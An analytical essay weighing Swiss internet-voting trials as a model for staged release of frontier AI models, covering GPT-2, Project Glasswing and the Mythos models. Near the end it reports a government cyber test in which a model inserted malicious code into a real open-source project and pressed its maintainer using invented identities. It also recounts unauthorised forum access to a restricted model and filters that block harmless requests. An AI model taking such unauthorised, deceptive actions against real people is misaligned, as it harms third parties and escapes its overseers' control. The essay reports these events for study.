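# Swiss internet voting trials as a precedent for the staged release of frontier AI models

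## The Swiss trials, staged AI release, and the argument that links them

Since 2004 Switzerland has let limited groups of voters use internet voting, known there as e-voting. Their votes count towards the result, but the authorities still treat every use of e-voting as a trial. They cap the number of participants and license each canton (one of the country's 26 member states) separately.

Developers of frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often release them in a way that looks similar. They give a new model to a small group first and to larger groups later, and they decide before each expansion whether to continue. The similarity suggests an argument that if a cautious democracy has handled a risky technology this way for two decades, perhaps AI developers can use the Swiss pattern as a template. That depends a good deal on what the Swiss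 actually did, and their record includes more setbacks than a short summary suggests.

### How a Swiss ballot works

The Swiss vote about four times a year and decide ten to fifteen federal proposals a year, along with cantonal and local questions. The cantons organise the voting. They receive the list of national questions about four months before a vote, and the municipalities start printing eight weeks before it, as an election official explained in Swissinfo's *How the world’s most frequent voters handle postal ballots*. Voters receive the papers at home three to four weeks before the voting Sunday and don't have to apply to vote by post. They fill in the ballot, sign a voter card as proof of identity and post both. In 2020 around 90% of voters did this, and the rest went to a polling station.

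Postal voting also spread slowly. It began in the late 1970s, entered federal law in 1994 and reached the last canton by 2006. By the time e-voting arrived, most Swiss voters had already stopped voting in person, so e-voting competes mainly with postal voting.

Postal voting works badly for Swiss citizens living abroad, more than 230,000 of whom are on the electoral roll. In 2021 the law let cantons send them voting papers no earlier than five weeks before a vote, and the papers had to arrive and be returned within that time. Swissinfo's *Why can’t voting papers be sent to the Swiss Abroad earlier?* estimated that almost 50,000 registered voters lived in countries where the slowest stated delivery times made this impossible. This worst-case figure assumes that people register at the same rate everywhere. Turnout among voters abroad had averaged 28% over the previous ten ballots, compared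 with 45% in Switzerland. The foreign ministry (FDFA) tells these voters in a leaflet that they must accept the risk of late papers. Some pay for couriers instead. People interviewed for Swissinfo's *Swiss Abroad forced to pay up to CHF100 for their votes* said this cost about 30 francs from Shanghai and 100 from Sri Lanka.

Their lobby, the Organisation of the Swiss Abroad, has campaigned for e-voting for more than twenty years and has some evidence that e-voting affects turnout. According to Swissinfo, it compared the 2015 and 2019 elections in cantons that had offered e-voting and then lost it, and found that turnout among Geneva's voters abroad had dropped from 32% to 21%. Some of that drop may be due to other differences between the two elections.

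Online voters in Lucerne still receive their voter card by post, six weeks before the ballot, according to Kanton Luzern's *E-Voting*. The electronic ballot box opens at noon on a Monday, four weeks before the vote, and closes at noon on the last Saturday before it. Voters use personal codes on the card to cast their vote and then check that it arrived as they intended, which specialists call individual verifiability. A voter who loses the card can no longer vote online.

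### From Geneva in 2004 to five cantons in 2026

The project started in 2000 with three pilot cantons, Geneva, Neuchâtel and Zurich. Geneva held the first online trials in a federal vote in 2004, and the other two followed in 2005. Voters abroad joined only in 2008, in Neuchâtel, though they now seem the obvious group to start with, according to *Milestones*, published by the Swiss Federal Chancellery, which sets the requirements for e-voting. By 2010, twelve cantons were taking part, using three competing systems, and by 2012 half of all voters abroad could vote online in federal ballots.

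One of the three systems, run by a consortium of cantons, ended in 2015 after the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, refused to approve it. The reason was a flaw in how the system protected voters' privacy, according to SwissCommunity, the website of the Organisation of the Swiss Abroad. Fourteen cantons still held trials that year. In December 2018 the Federal Council was confident enough to consult the country on ending the trial phase and making e-voting a standard third way to vote.

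Within months, Switzerland had no e-voting. Swiss Post, the national postal company, published the source code of its new system in early 2019, and outside researchers found serious flaws in it. Geneva had already decided to give up its own system, and it moved the shutdown up to June. Swiss Post withdrew its older system from July. On 26 June the Federal Council shelved the plan for regular operation.

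Accounts differ on who ended the trials. Swissinfo's *Most Swiss Abroad won’t be able to vote online* says the government stopped them for security reasons. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights*, the explanatory report for the later reform, says the two providers withdrew their systems. The Chancellery's wording fits the dated decisions better. The difference matters for anyone citing 2019 as a case of a regulator saying no.

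Under rules in force since 1 July 2022, a canton needs a basic licence from the Federal Council, which covers several ballots and a stated part of the electorate, and an authorisation from the Chancellery before each ballot. Only systems with complete verifiability qualify, meaning that auditors can also check mathematically that every recorded vote was counted correctly. E-voting is limited to 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the national one, but voters abroad and certain voters with disabilities are not counted when calculating these limits.

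Under these rules, Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau resumed online voting trials on 18 June 2023 with Swiss Post's rebuilt system. They had asked to admit about 65,000 voters, or 1.2% of the Swiss electorate, according to *Federal Council approves resumption of online voting trials* (2023). Graubünden joined in March 2024. When the Federal Council renewed the four cantons' licences, it announced that they had asked to admit about 159,500 voters for the September 2025 ballot.

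On 8 March 2026, Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 online votes, which went uncounted. Its trials have been on hold since. The Swiss Federal Chancellery let the other three cantons continue in June, after they had reviewed their own procedures (*Media releases*). Lucerne resumed e-voting in September and Neuchâtel on 29 November. Five cantons offered e-voting that day, and about 222,000 people, 3.95% of the electorate, were entitled to use it, according to advance figures in La Télé's *Feu vert au vote électronique à Neuchâtel jusqu'en 2028* (2026).

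Neuchâtel had permission to offer online voting to roughly 39,500 voters. Of these, 19,115 registered and 9,755 voted online, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). The size of a stage can therefore mean the number of people who are eligible, who register or who take part, and in Neuchâtel about four times as many people were eligible as took part. The same ambiguity arises when AI developers announce how many organisations have access to a model.

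Fifteen cantons have together held more than 300 trials in federal ballots. The number of cantons taking part rose to 14 in 2015, fell to zero in 2019 and is now five. All five plan to widen access, and Geneva wants to return, this time using Swiss Post's system, as Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026) reported.

### What staged release means for an AI model

Staged release means giving successively larger groups access to a model, and deciding before each expansion whether to proceed. A full sequence has five steps. The developer's own staff use the model first. Outside testers then probe it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The third step is vetted access, which limits use to organisations or people the developer has approved. The fourth is general release, which opens the model to anyone through the developer's service. The fifth is open weights,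 which means the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. Developers often skip steps, and many never take the last one.

The literature divides AI release differently. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and counts staged release as one of them. This is slightly odd, since staging is a way of moving between the other levels. Solaiman usefully explains that the time between stages is for work that reduces risk, such as watching for malicious use and studying possible harms, and that serious research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. An interviewee quoted in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described steps in which the developer first releases papers and the general architecture, then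 gives access through an interface, and finally releases the weights.

The last step takes away powers that the developer keeps in the others. A developer who hosts a model can monitor use, limit it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and points out that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. A developer can also lose them earlier than it intends. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

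### GPT-2, the early example

The best-known early case of staged release is OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which came in four sizes. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

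Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave OpenAI's reasons for staged release. Performance tends to improve with size, so findings from a smaller model could inform the decision on whether to release the next one. The public would also have time to adjust. Four research institutions studied the larger versions early under a legal agreement. One examined how readily people believe the model's text, and another examined how terrorists might use the model. OpenAI also monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that skilled groups, such as those working for states, are much harder to observe, so the monitoring was informative mainly about amateurs.

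GPT-2 is a poor match for the Swiss trials in one respect, because OpenAI staged the release by model size. At every stage, anyone in the world could download the released models, and nobody could recall them. The Swiss equivalent would be to open e-voting to the entire electorate on day one, but only for minor questions. Only OpenAI's four partner institutions resemble a limited first group.

OpenAI also learned that others could release a model it was withholding. Students working independently replicated GPT-2 during those months, and one group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could rebuild the model.

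The pauses have since become much shorter, at least for models whose developers mean to publish the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published GPT-2's largest weights 264 days after announcing the model. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were published on the day each model was announced. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening hosted access. Five hand-picked models are too few to establish a trend, but eleven days is much less time than Solaiman thought serious research would need.

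### Proof, template or source of questions

People who cite a past case may be doing one of three things, and the Swiss trials don't serve all of them equally well.

One case is enough to prove that something can be done. The Swiss record proves that a government can keep a technology in trial status for 22 years while using it in binding votes, lose it completely, and start again on a smaller scale under stricter rules. This is evidence against the claim that no institution could hold back a popular technology for so long, although e-voting was perhaps not that popular. In the Swissinfo survey of all 26 cantons, 16 had no concrete plans for e-voting, most often because of the cost. Some of the Swiss restraint was therefore due to low demand, whereas demand for frontier AI models is high.

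They may instead want a design to copy, which requires much more: the design must have worked, and for reasons that also hold in the new setting. Two differences are clear before any detailed test. A voting system does one thing, and everyone knows what a correct result looks like, whereas people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. And if a canton doesn't offer e-voting, nobody else can offer it there, whereas an AI developer controls only its own model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it made available a capable reasoning model that no American laboratory's release plan could control. Solaiman was wary of borrowing even from open-source software, because the systems work so differently that its lessons seldom carry over directly.

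The third and most modest use of a past case is to suggest questions that the people planning a release might not have thought to ask, such as who wrote the condition for the next stage, and when. A failure is as useful for this as a success, and sometimes more so. The Swiss case would therefore be worth studying even if every attempt to copy it were a mistake.

### The argument in six premises

Nobody seems to have published an argument about releasing AI models based on Swiss e-voting. The closest published discussion is a passage in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which treats staged release and pilot studies as a single way of learning how an AI system affects institutions. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, which sets out what would have to be true for the Swiss pattern to serve as a template for AI release.

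1. The organiser can choose a suitable first group. Some people gain more than others from early access, the organiser can tell who they are, and their use of the system is worth learning from. In Switzerland the usual candidates are voters abroad. In AI they are the users whom a developer vets.

2. A small group keeps the harm small. If something goes wrong, the damage grows roughly with the number of users. This would fail wherever a few users can do damage out of all proportion to their number, or where a few votes decide the result.

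3. A small trial shows how a large one would go. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* names two weaknesses here. What a pilot shows may not carry over to new contexts, and a realistic pilot already exposes real people to the system.

4. Growth depends on conditions fixed in advance. Before a stage begins, somebody has written down what must be true at its end for the next one to start. Otherwise "staged" may mean no more than "slow".

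5. Someone other than the operator can refuse. In Switzerland the Federal Council and the Chancellery hold that power on paper. In AI, Solaiman found in 2023 that the organisations building the systems largely decided on release themselves. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing theirs after an unflattering finding. A board of that kind would decide who comes in. It would not necessarily have the power to stop the next stage.

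6. The operator can undo a stage. If the news is bad, access can shrink again and the effects can be put right. A developer that hosts its model can do at least the first of these.

If all six hold, a developer that follows the pattern finds serious problems while they are still small, and it stops, or someone else stops it, before they grow. The Swiss case would have to support this conclusion.

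The premises depend on one another, and premises 2 and 3 are in tension. Making the first group smaller and safer supports premise 2 but weakens premise 3, because a few friendly users will not run into the problems that millions of strangers would. Premise 4 depends on premise 3, since a condition for growth is only as good as the evidence that goes into it. If premise 6 fails, the decision to enlarge becomes final, so the conditions and the outside refusal have to be right the first time. The answer may therefore differ from step to step, and an argument that works for the move from vetted access to general release may still fail for open weights.

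A premise may be true of Swiss e-voting but false of AI models, which is how analogies usually break down. It may also be false of both, in which case there was never a working Swiss design to copy. The first premise needs care on this second point, because the Swiss ran their trials for four years before including any voters from abroad.

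## Choosing the first group: voters abroad and vetted AI users

Geneva, Neuchâtel and Zurich held their first trials mainly with people living in Switzerland, because they wanted to find out whether e-voting was feasible. Ten more cantons joined from 2009, and all ten started with voters abroad, for different reasons from those of the first three. The Federal Council described both choices in its evaluation of the trials up to 2012 (Bundesrat, 2013).

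An organiser may give a group access first for at least four reasons. The group may need the system more than others do. It may be small, so that a failure affects few people. The organiser may be able to monitor its members' use closely. Or the group may resemble later users, so that its experience predicts theirs. These reasons often favour different groups. The people who need a system most usually differ from everyone else in some way that creates the need, so they are a poor sample of later users.

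### Why the Swiss turned to voters abroad

In its early trials, Zurich chose communes (municipalities) that together resembled the canton as a whole. When it expanded e-voting between 2008 and 2011, it picked communes of different sizes, in different regions and with different software suppliers, and tried to cover as many districts as possible. By the end, about 100,000 people, or 12.5% of the canton's voters, could vote online.

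In 2006 the Federal Council, with parliament's support, gave voters abroad priority for e-voting because late post regularly kept them from voting. When cantons later explained why they had introduced e-voting, they cited this federal position more often than any other reason.

Voters abroad were also easy to find, since the electoral register shows who they are. Voters with disabilities, especially those with poor eyesight, had a comparable claim, and the Federal Council wanted to give them priority too. But the register doesn't record disability, and officials found it hard to define who would qualify. The electorate limit also still applied to these voters, and by 2013 only a small fraction of them could vote online.

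### How much they need it, and what they risk

*Five Years of Internet Voting for Swiss Expatriates*, a review of the trials, found that half of those eligible to vote online from abroad did so, and that people were more likely to vote online the farther they lived from Switzerland. Among residents the figure was around 20%, according to the Bundesrat evaluation, which is unsurprising given how well postal voting works for them.

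There is also decent evidence that e-voting increases turnout among voters abroad. *Internet Voting and Expatriate Voter Turnout* (2020) put the increase at around 5 percentage points in preliminary results, which is a lot for a group with such low turnout. A later study, *Internet voting increases expatriate voter turnout*, used an unexpected federal intervention that suspended e-voting in four of eight cantons. This made it possible to compare the change in turnout where voters had lost e-voting with the change where they had kept it, which is a better test than comparing two Geneva elections four years apart.

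But the need is narrower than campaigners used to claim. In March 2023 the Federal Council reported that voting papers reach the great majority of voters abroad in time. The problems were in distant countries such as Australia, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Africa and Uruguay. The Organisation of the Swiss Abroad (ASO) acknowledges in its *Factsheet* (2024) that it had always argued that all voters abroad were affected, and now argues this mainly for those overseas. The Federal Council's report still favoured e-voting as a remedy. The alternatives, including couriers, earlier dispatch and voting by proxy, looked less promising, according to Bühlmann's summary in *Stärkung der Partizipation von Auslandschweizern und Auslandschweizerinnen*.

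In 2011 about 62% of Swiss citizens abroad lived in Europe. A voter in Munich belongs to the same priority group as a voter in Montevideo, though only the voter in Montevideo is likely to have serious trouble with the post.

For years the Federal Council admitted only voters living in the EU or in countries that had signed the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, because some other countries forbid encrypted communication. This kept out many of the people with the strongest claim, since post was often especially bad in the excluded countries. In 2013 the Federal Council proposed to drop the restriction, warn voters about the legal risk and let them decide.

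E-voting also spares voters from posting a ballot back, but their polling card still has to reach them. The Federal Council (2025) noted that even in Graubünden, whose process is largely paperless, voters receive the card by post. Neuchâtel has removed a delay at the registration stage. Since May 2026, voters there have been able to open the necessary account entirely online with a recognised digital identity, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral donne son feu vert aux essais de vote électronique* (2026). Postal delays remain a problem when ballots are close together, and Neuchâtel's chancellor, Séverine Despland, gave the second round of an election as an example in La Télé's *Vote électronique à Neuchâtel* (2026).

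Voters abroad need online voting because they live far away, and that distance also leaves them few alternatives if it fails. If the website goes down on the last Saturday, a resident may still be able to reach a polling station, but someone in Manila can't, and it is too late to post a ballot. Lawbrary's *Ordinance on Swiss Persons and Institutions Abroad* requires six weeks' notice even from voters who plan to travel home and collect their papers from the commune. The votes that Basel-Stadt lost in March 2026 came from voters abroad and residents with disabilities, because nobody else there could vote online. Need justifies giving these people a system that works, but it is a weaker reason for them to go first than it appears, because they are at greater risk than others if the system fails.

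### Small, but exempt from the limit

The Swiss Confederation's *Ordinance on Political Rights* limits how many residents may use e-voting but exempts voters abroad, who make up only about 4% of the Swiss electorate. A canton may therefore admit all its voters abroad the first time it offers e-voting. The Swiss Federal Chancellery calls them a "special target group" and explains that the limit should not stand in the way of offering them e-voting. The rule is thus the reverse of the familiar picture of a cautious state that restricts a risky technology to citizens overseas.

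One disadvantage of a very small group is cost. The canton of Uri, which has fewer than 30,000 voters, told Swissinfo that an internet voting system would not be viable for it.

Voters abroad are hard to observe. Ballot secrecy rules out watching how anyone votes, at home or abroad, so the ordinance requires cantons to supply anonymous statistics after each trial and the Chancellery to have the effects on turnout and voting habits studied. This works for counting users but is less useful for learning why a voter in Cape Town gave up halfway. A canton could more easily find out why voters in a nearby commune did so.

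Early online voters abroad are a reasonable guide to the residents who will choose e-voting first, because the two groups have similar traits. *Internet Voting for Expatriates* found that people who vote online from abroad tend to be young and male, with some signs of an upper-class bias. The review of the first five years adds computer skills and political knowledge. These traits are also typical of people who vote online within Switzerland. Early users abroad are a worse guide to the older or less confident residents who might follow. Registration probably makes them less representative still, because it attracts people who were going to vote anyway. In Neuchâtel, 51% of those registered for e-voting used it in November 2026, while turnout in the whole canton was 42%.

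### The move to residents

By 29 November 2026, Lucerne was the only canton that still limited e-voting to voters abroad. The table uses the figures Inside IT collected from the cantons the next day.

| Canton | Who could vote online | Reported use | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graubünden | Voters abroad and residents of selected communes | 10,595 registered | 48 of 100 communes from February 2027 |
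| Lucerne | About 7,070 voters abroad | About 1,850 voted online | Six communes from 2028 |
| Neuchâtel | Voters abroad and residents, after registering | 19,115 registered, 9,755 voted online | Expansion planned, no date given |
| St Gallen | Voters abroad and residents of 66 of 75 communes | 16,740 voted online on federal questions | Expansion planned, no date given |
| Thurgau | About 5,440 voters abroad and residents of five communes | No figure given | More communes, probably from 2027 |

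Residents may already be the main users of online voting. In St Gallen, 14,330 people voted online on the cantonal questions, 2,410 fewer than on the federal ones. Voters abroad probably account for most of the difference, since many cantons exclude them from cantonal ballots. If so, residents cast about 85% of St Gallen's online votes.

About 26% of Lucerne's eligible voters abroad voted online, but many of the others probably didn't vote at all. If turnout was near the usual level for voters abroad, most of those who took part did so online. ICTjournal's *Lucerne peut à nouveau tester le vote électronique* (2026) reported that Lucerne doesn't require voters abroad to register.

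The 48 communes in Graubünden's expansion contain about 66% of the canton's voters, far above the 30% federal limit for residents. The canton can open e-voting to all 48 communes because residents have to register, and it can stop registration at the limit.

The cantons have followed different sequences. St Gallen admitted residents of some pilot communes as soon as trials resumed in 2023, whereas Thurgau began with only voters abroad. Lucerne comes closest to a textbook staged release. It has started with voters abroad and will add six communes, from the village of Doppleschwand to the city of Lucerne. In 2029 it will evaluate the results and decide whether to open e-voting to the whole canton, according to Kanton Luzern.

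### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and gave access only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, including thousands that nobody had known about. That ability can help both defenders repairing software and attackers trying to break in. Nolan (2026) recounted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first considered models of this class too dangerous for general release.

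The company called the scheme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven are Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

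On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many worked in fields that the first group had covered poorly, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. By then the first group of roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet security requirements before they got access.

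A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public and gave Mythos 5 to the vetted partners who already had the Preview. The timing is odd, because on 2 June the company had written that general release of Mythos-level abilities would need very robust safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. On 9 June Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

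The two statements are compatible, given what the public received. Fable 5 blocks responses in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and biology, and usually hands such requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Blocking much of the subject avoids the harder problem Anthropic described on 2 June, which is building a safeguard precise enough to stop attackers while still helping defenders. Even so, a reader of the June announcement would hardly have expected a public release seven days later.

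In Switzerland, residents join the same voting system that voters abroad are using. In its second stage, Anthropic instead offered a restricted model to everyone and another model to partners it had vetted. What the partners learned about finding software flaws was of limited help in predicting how the public would use a model that mostly declines such work.

Of the four reasons, need applies most strongly to Glasswing. Anthropic expected other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and the maintainers of essential software had the most to gain from a head start. The group was also fairly easy to monitor, because Anthropic provided the model as a hosted service and the partners shared what they found. Its size is harder to judge, because some of the roughly 200 organisations employ tens of thousands of engineers and the announcements don't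 include the number of people who had access.

### Legal status and company vetting

The FDFA's *Political rights* lists three conditions for a Swiss citizen to become a voter abroad: living abroad, being at least 18 and registering with a Swiss embassy or consulate. The citizen then applies to join the electoral register. If the canton offers e-voting to voters abroad, no official judges whether the individual deserves it. Residents usually qualify by living in a participating commune and registering. People can work out for themselves whether they qualify, and they can use a legal complaint procedure if something goes wrong.

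Anthropic chooses its own partners. It has published general criteria, but a rejected organisation can't easily tell whether the company applied them correctly, and the announcements don't mention an appeal process. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the user's conduct, as when the US government issued a directive to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Still, AI developers would have trouble adopting the Swiss rule, because they need vetting to help keep attackers out. Limiting an online ballot to citizens abroad does little to keep attackers away, since they don't need to be voters to attack it. But an attacker may be one of an AI model's users. A rule that admitted every hospital or every software company would also admit those with security so poor that criminals could steal their access.

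That is a good argument for vetting, but it doesn't show who should do it. An outside body could apply the same security requirements and publish its reasons. Anthropic plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which would give many more organisations these abilities for specific defensive tasks. If the company published the programme's tests in enough detail, applicants could more nearly tell in advance whether they qualify, as Swiss voters can by reading the rule.

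The choice of first group also depends on its purpose. With GPT-2, OpenAI gave early access to four research institutions that wanted to study the model's effects. Anthropic mainly chose organisations with software to defend. Researchers are the better choice for learning about a model and defenders for reducing the damage it might do, so a developer that wants both probably needs a first group of each kind.

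### What expert users can reveal

Security engineers at Cisco or Google don't represent the general public well, and they represent criminals even less. They are skilled, they have reputations to protect, and Anthropic selected them partly because it considered them safe.

The partners can still show what a model is capable of. An attacker with the same model could have found many of the 10,000 serious flaws they found, so their results are evidence of the danger even though they meant well. Experts are better first users for this purpose than ordinary customers, who would probably never have asked the model to search an operating system for weaknesses.

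Testers can also imitate hostile users. Anthropic told Nolan that it had tested its filters extensively against attempts to get around them. Because these attacks were deliberate, the evidence didn't depend on the partners being typical users. But testers can only try the attacks they think of, and a public release gives far more people a chance to find others.

Ordinary users are the bigger gap. Penn acknowledged that the filters might block some harmless requests at first and said Anthropic would improve them after launch. In early data, at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any handover to the older model. This figure does not measure how many of the handovers were mistakes, which are what an ordinary user would notice. The Glasswing partners could hardly have helped answer that, because they were using the model for the kind of work that the public version restricts. Anthropic had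 experience with filters on earlier models, including complaints that they blocked too much, but the first large test of these filters on the public was the general release.

Zurich's mixed selection of communes and Lucerne's six future ones are attempts to include different kinds of ordinary voters before including everybody. This is a better practice to copy than starting with voters abroad. A developer could do something similar by giving the restricted model to a random few per cent of its customers for some weeks. Vetted experts would still come first, to test the dangerous abilities, and the random group would test everything else.

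### The advantage of going first

Early access to e-voting gives voters abroad a practical way to vote, which residents largely have already. It may raise their turnout and slightly increase their weight in the result, but nobody has a fair claim to an advantage that comes from other people's ballots arriving late. The unfairness among voters abroad is more serious. In November 2026, 21 of the 26 cantons offered no e-voting, so two neighbours in Uruguay could have quite different chances of voting, depending on where in Switzerland they were registered.

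Glasswing is harder to defend on these grounds, because its first members included some of the richest companies in the world, and Anthropic subsidised them with credits. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that were left out, and JPMorganChase competes with other banks. Even if partners used the model only for defence, a security company that finds more flaws has a better product to sell.

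The best reply is that admitting everyone on the same day would not have been neutral either, because attackers would have received the model before defenders had time to repair the flaws it finds. Delaying access for everyone would have wasted the head start if other developers were really only 6 to 12 months behind. Much of the benefit also reaches people without access, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who uses the software is safer.

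This works well for widely shared software but does little for a hospital or water company that runs its own unusual system and isn't a partner. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic offered others some help, including a security product built on its public models and, for trusted teams that asked, the tools it had developed for partners.

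Choosing members by how many other people depend on their code, as Anthropic did in June, is easier to justify than choosing them by size or commercial importance. But a partner's discovery protects people outside the programme only after someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix, and Anthropic reported that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

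## Whether a small group of users keeps the harm small

Starting with a small group ought to limit the damage if something goes wrong. In a ballot, each participant has one vote, so even the worst e-voting failure can't lose or falsify more votes than people cast online.

### Lost votes and altered votes

Suppose a canton loses K electronic votes and yes is ahead in the votes it did count. In the worst case for yes, all the missing votes were against, and counting them would have reduced the lead by K. The result is therefore in doubt only if the lead is at most K. If the lead is exactly K, the missing votes could produce a tie but not a reversal.

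When an attacker changes a no vote to a yes, the no side loses a vote and the yes side gains one, so the gap between them changes by two. If the attacker secretly alters K votes, the counted gap can differ from the true one by up to 2K.

A realistic K is 2,048, the number of votes that Basel-Stadt couldn't decrypt in March 2026. If the other votes were 26,000 yes to 24,500 no (an invented count), the gap would be 1,500, so the missing votes could overturn the result. But at least 1,775 of them, or 87%, would have to be no votes, which is unlikely unless online voters think very differently from everyone else.

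Now suppose that the canton counted all its votes, but an attacker had changed 2,048 of them from no to yes. The true result would be 23,952 yes to 26,548 no, a clear rejection. With the same reported count, the true result would still be a narrow defeat if the attacker had changed only 751 votes, about 1.5% of the total.

A canton that loses votes knows how many are missing. If an attacker alters votes without being noticed, the number affected, K, is unknown, and the only certain upper limit is the number of votes cast online. Complete verifiability should let auditors detect the change, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery also requires plausibility checks, such as comparing the online result with votes cast by post and at polling stations. If those checks fail, the electorate limit still helps. Suppose 10% of all votes arrive online, which is roughly what the national limit allows, excluding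 exempt groups. If an attacker altered all of them, a reported result of 60% to 40% could conceal a tie, but with any wider margin the reported winner would be correct. If the cantons instead lost all the online votes, the outcome would be in doubt only if the winning side had no more than about 56% of the remaining votes.

The calculation has to be done for each count that matters. Amendments to the Swiss constitution need a majority of cantons as well as of voters, so 2,048 votes that are trivial nationally might decide whether Basel-Stadt counts for or against an amendment. They did not change any outcome on 8 March, because the federal results were clear and Basel-Stadt had no cantonal questions, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*.

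### Harm that doesn't depend on the margin

The affected voters still lost their votes. Christine D'Souza, a former Basel politician who lives just across the French border, protested outside the city hall with a sign reading "My vote doesn't count." She complained that the canton had told voters about the problem too late for her to vote again. Marco Greiner of the cantonal chancellery acknowledged to a Swiss broadcaster that preventing someone from voting violates their political rights. This kind of harm is roughly proportional to the number of online voters, so a small trial limits it.

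A breach of secrecy could reveal how thousands of people voted without changing a single vote, so the damage would be zero if measured by the number of votes changed. A small trial limits how many people are exposed, but a canton can't make their votes secret again.

Keeping a trial small does least to protect trust. Online voting worked normally in the other three cantons that day, yet the political scientist Michael Hermann told Swissinfo that the failure would set e-voting back years. He also rejected the canton's distinction between the handling error and Swiss Post's system, arguing that a secure system shouldn't allow such an error. Voters elsewhere may well agree, and if they do, about 2,000 lost votes can damage a project intended for millions.

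The second premise therefore holds fairly well for Swiss results and for individual rights, and less well for public confidence.

### Why an AI user isn't like a voter

Limiting the number of users puts a useful ceiling on total harm only if someone knows the most harm each user can do. Swiss law sets that maximum at one vote for anyone who uses the voting system properly. Nobody has a comparable figure for a frontier AI model.

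A single customer can run many copies of a model at once and leave them working unattended. Their work can affect people who never agreed to take part in a trial. One misuse of the model could harm far more people than there were users in the first group, based on Anthropic's estimate of what an attack on a typical Glasswing partner could do.

Keeping the group small still helps, because it reduces the chance that a malicious or careless person is in it. Suppose each user independently has one chance in 10,000 of causing a disaster. With 50 users, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.5%, and with 50,000 it is about 99%. But the first disaster would be just as large in either group. Unlike a limit on e-voters, which makes the worst case smaller, a limit on AI users mostly makes it less likely.

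### The forum that got into Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that, despite Anthropic's vetting, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg's source said the group was still using the model regularly two weeks later, though not for cybersecurity.

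Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's environment or of any effect on its own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, wasn't surprised by the leak. Lindner said that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies then using the model, and that each addition made a leak more likely. He also inferred that China must have obtained access, but this was a guess. His more modest point about numbers is convincing, because limiting access to 40 organisations doesn't limit it to a small group of people.

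Someone who steals a Swiss voter's codes can cast only one vote, but the forum's members could use the model as often as they liked. If they did no damage, it was because they didn't try to, not because Anthropic's first group was small.

### The July test

In the second case, the user was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and that almost any vetting procedure would approve. It ran a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to find protected data in a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

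Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but added that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that their failure had depended on people being vigilant.

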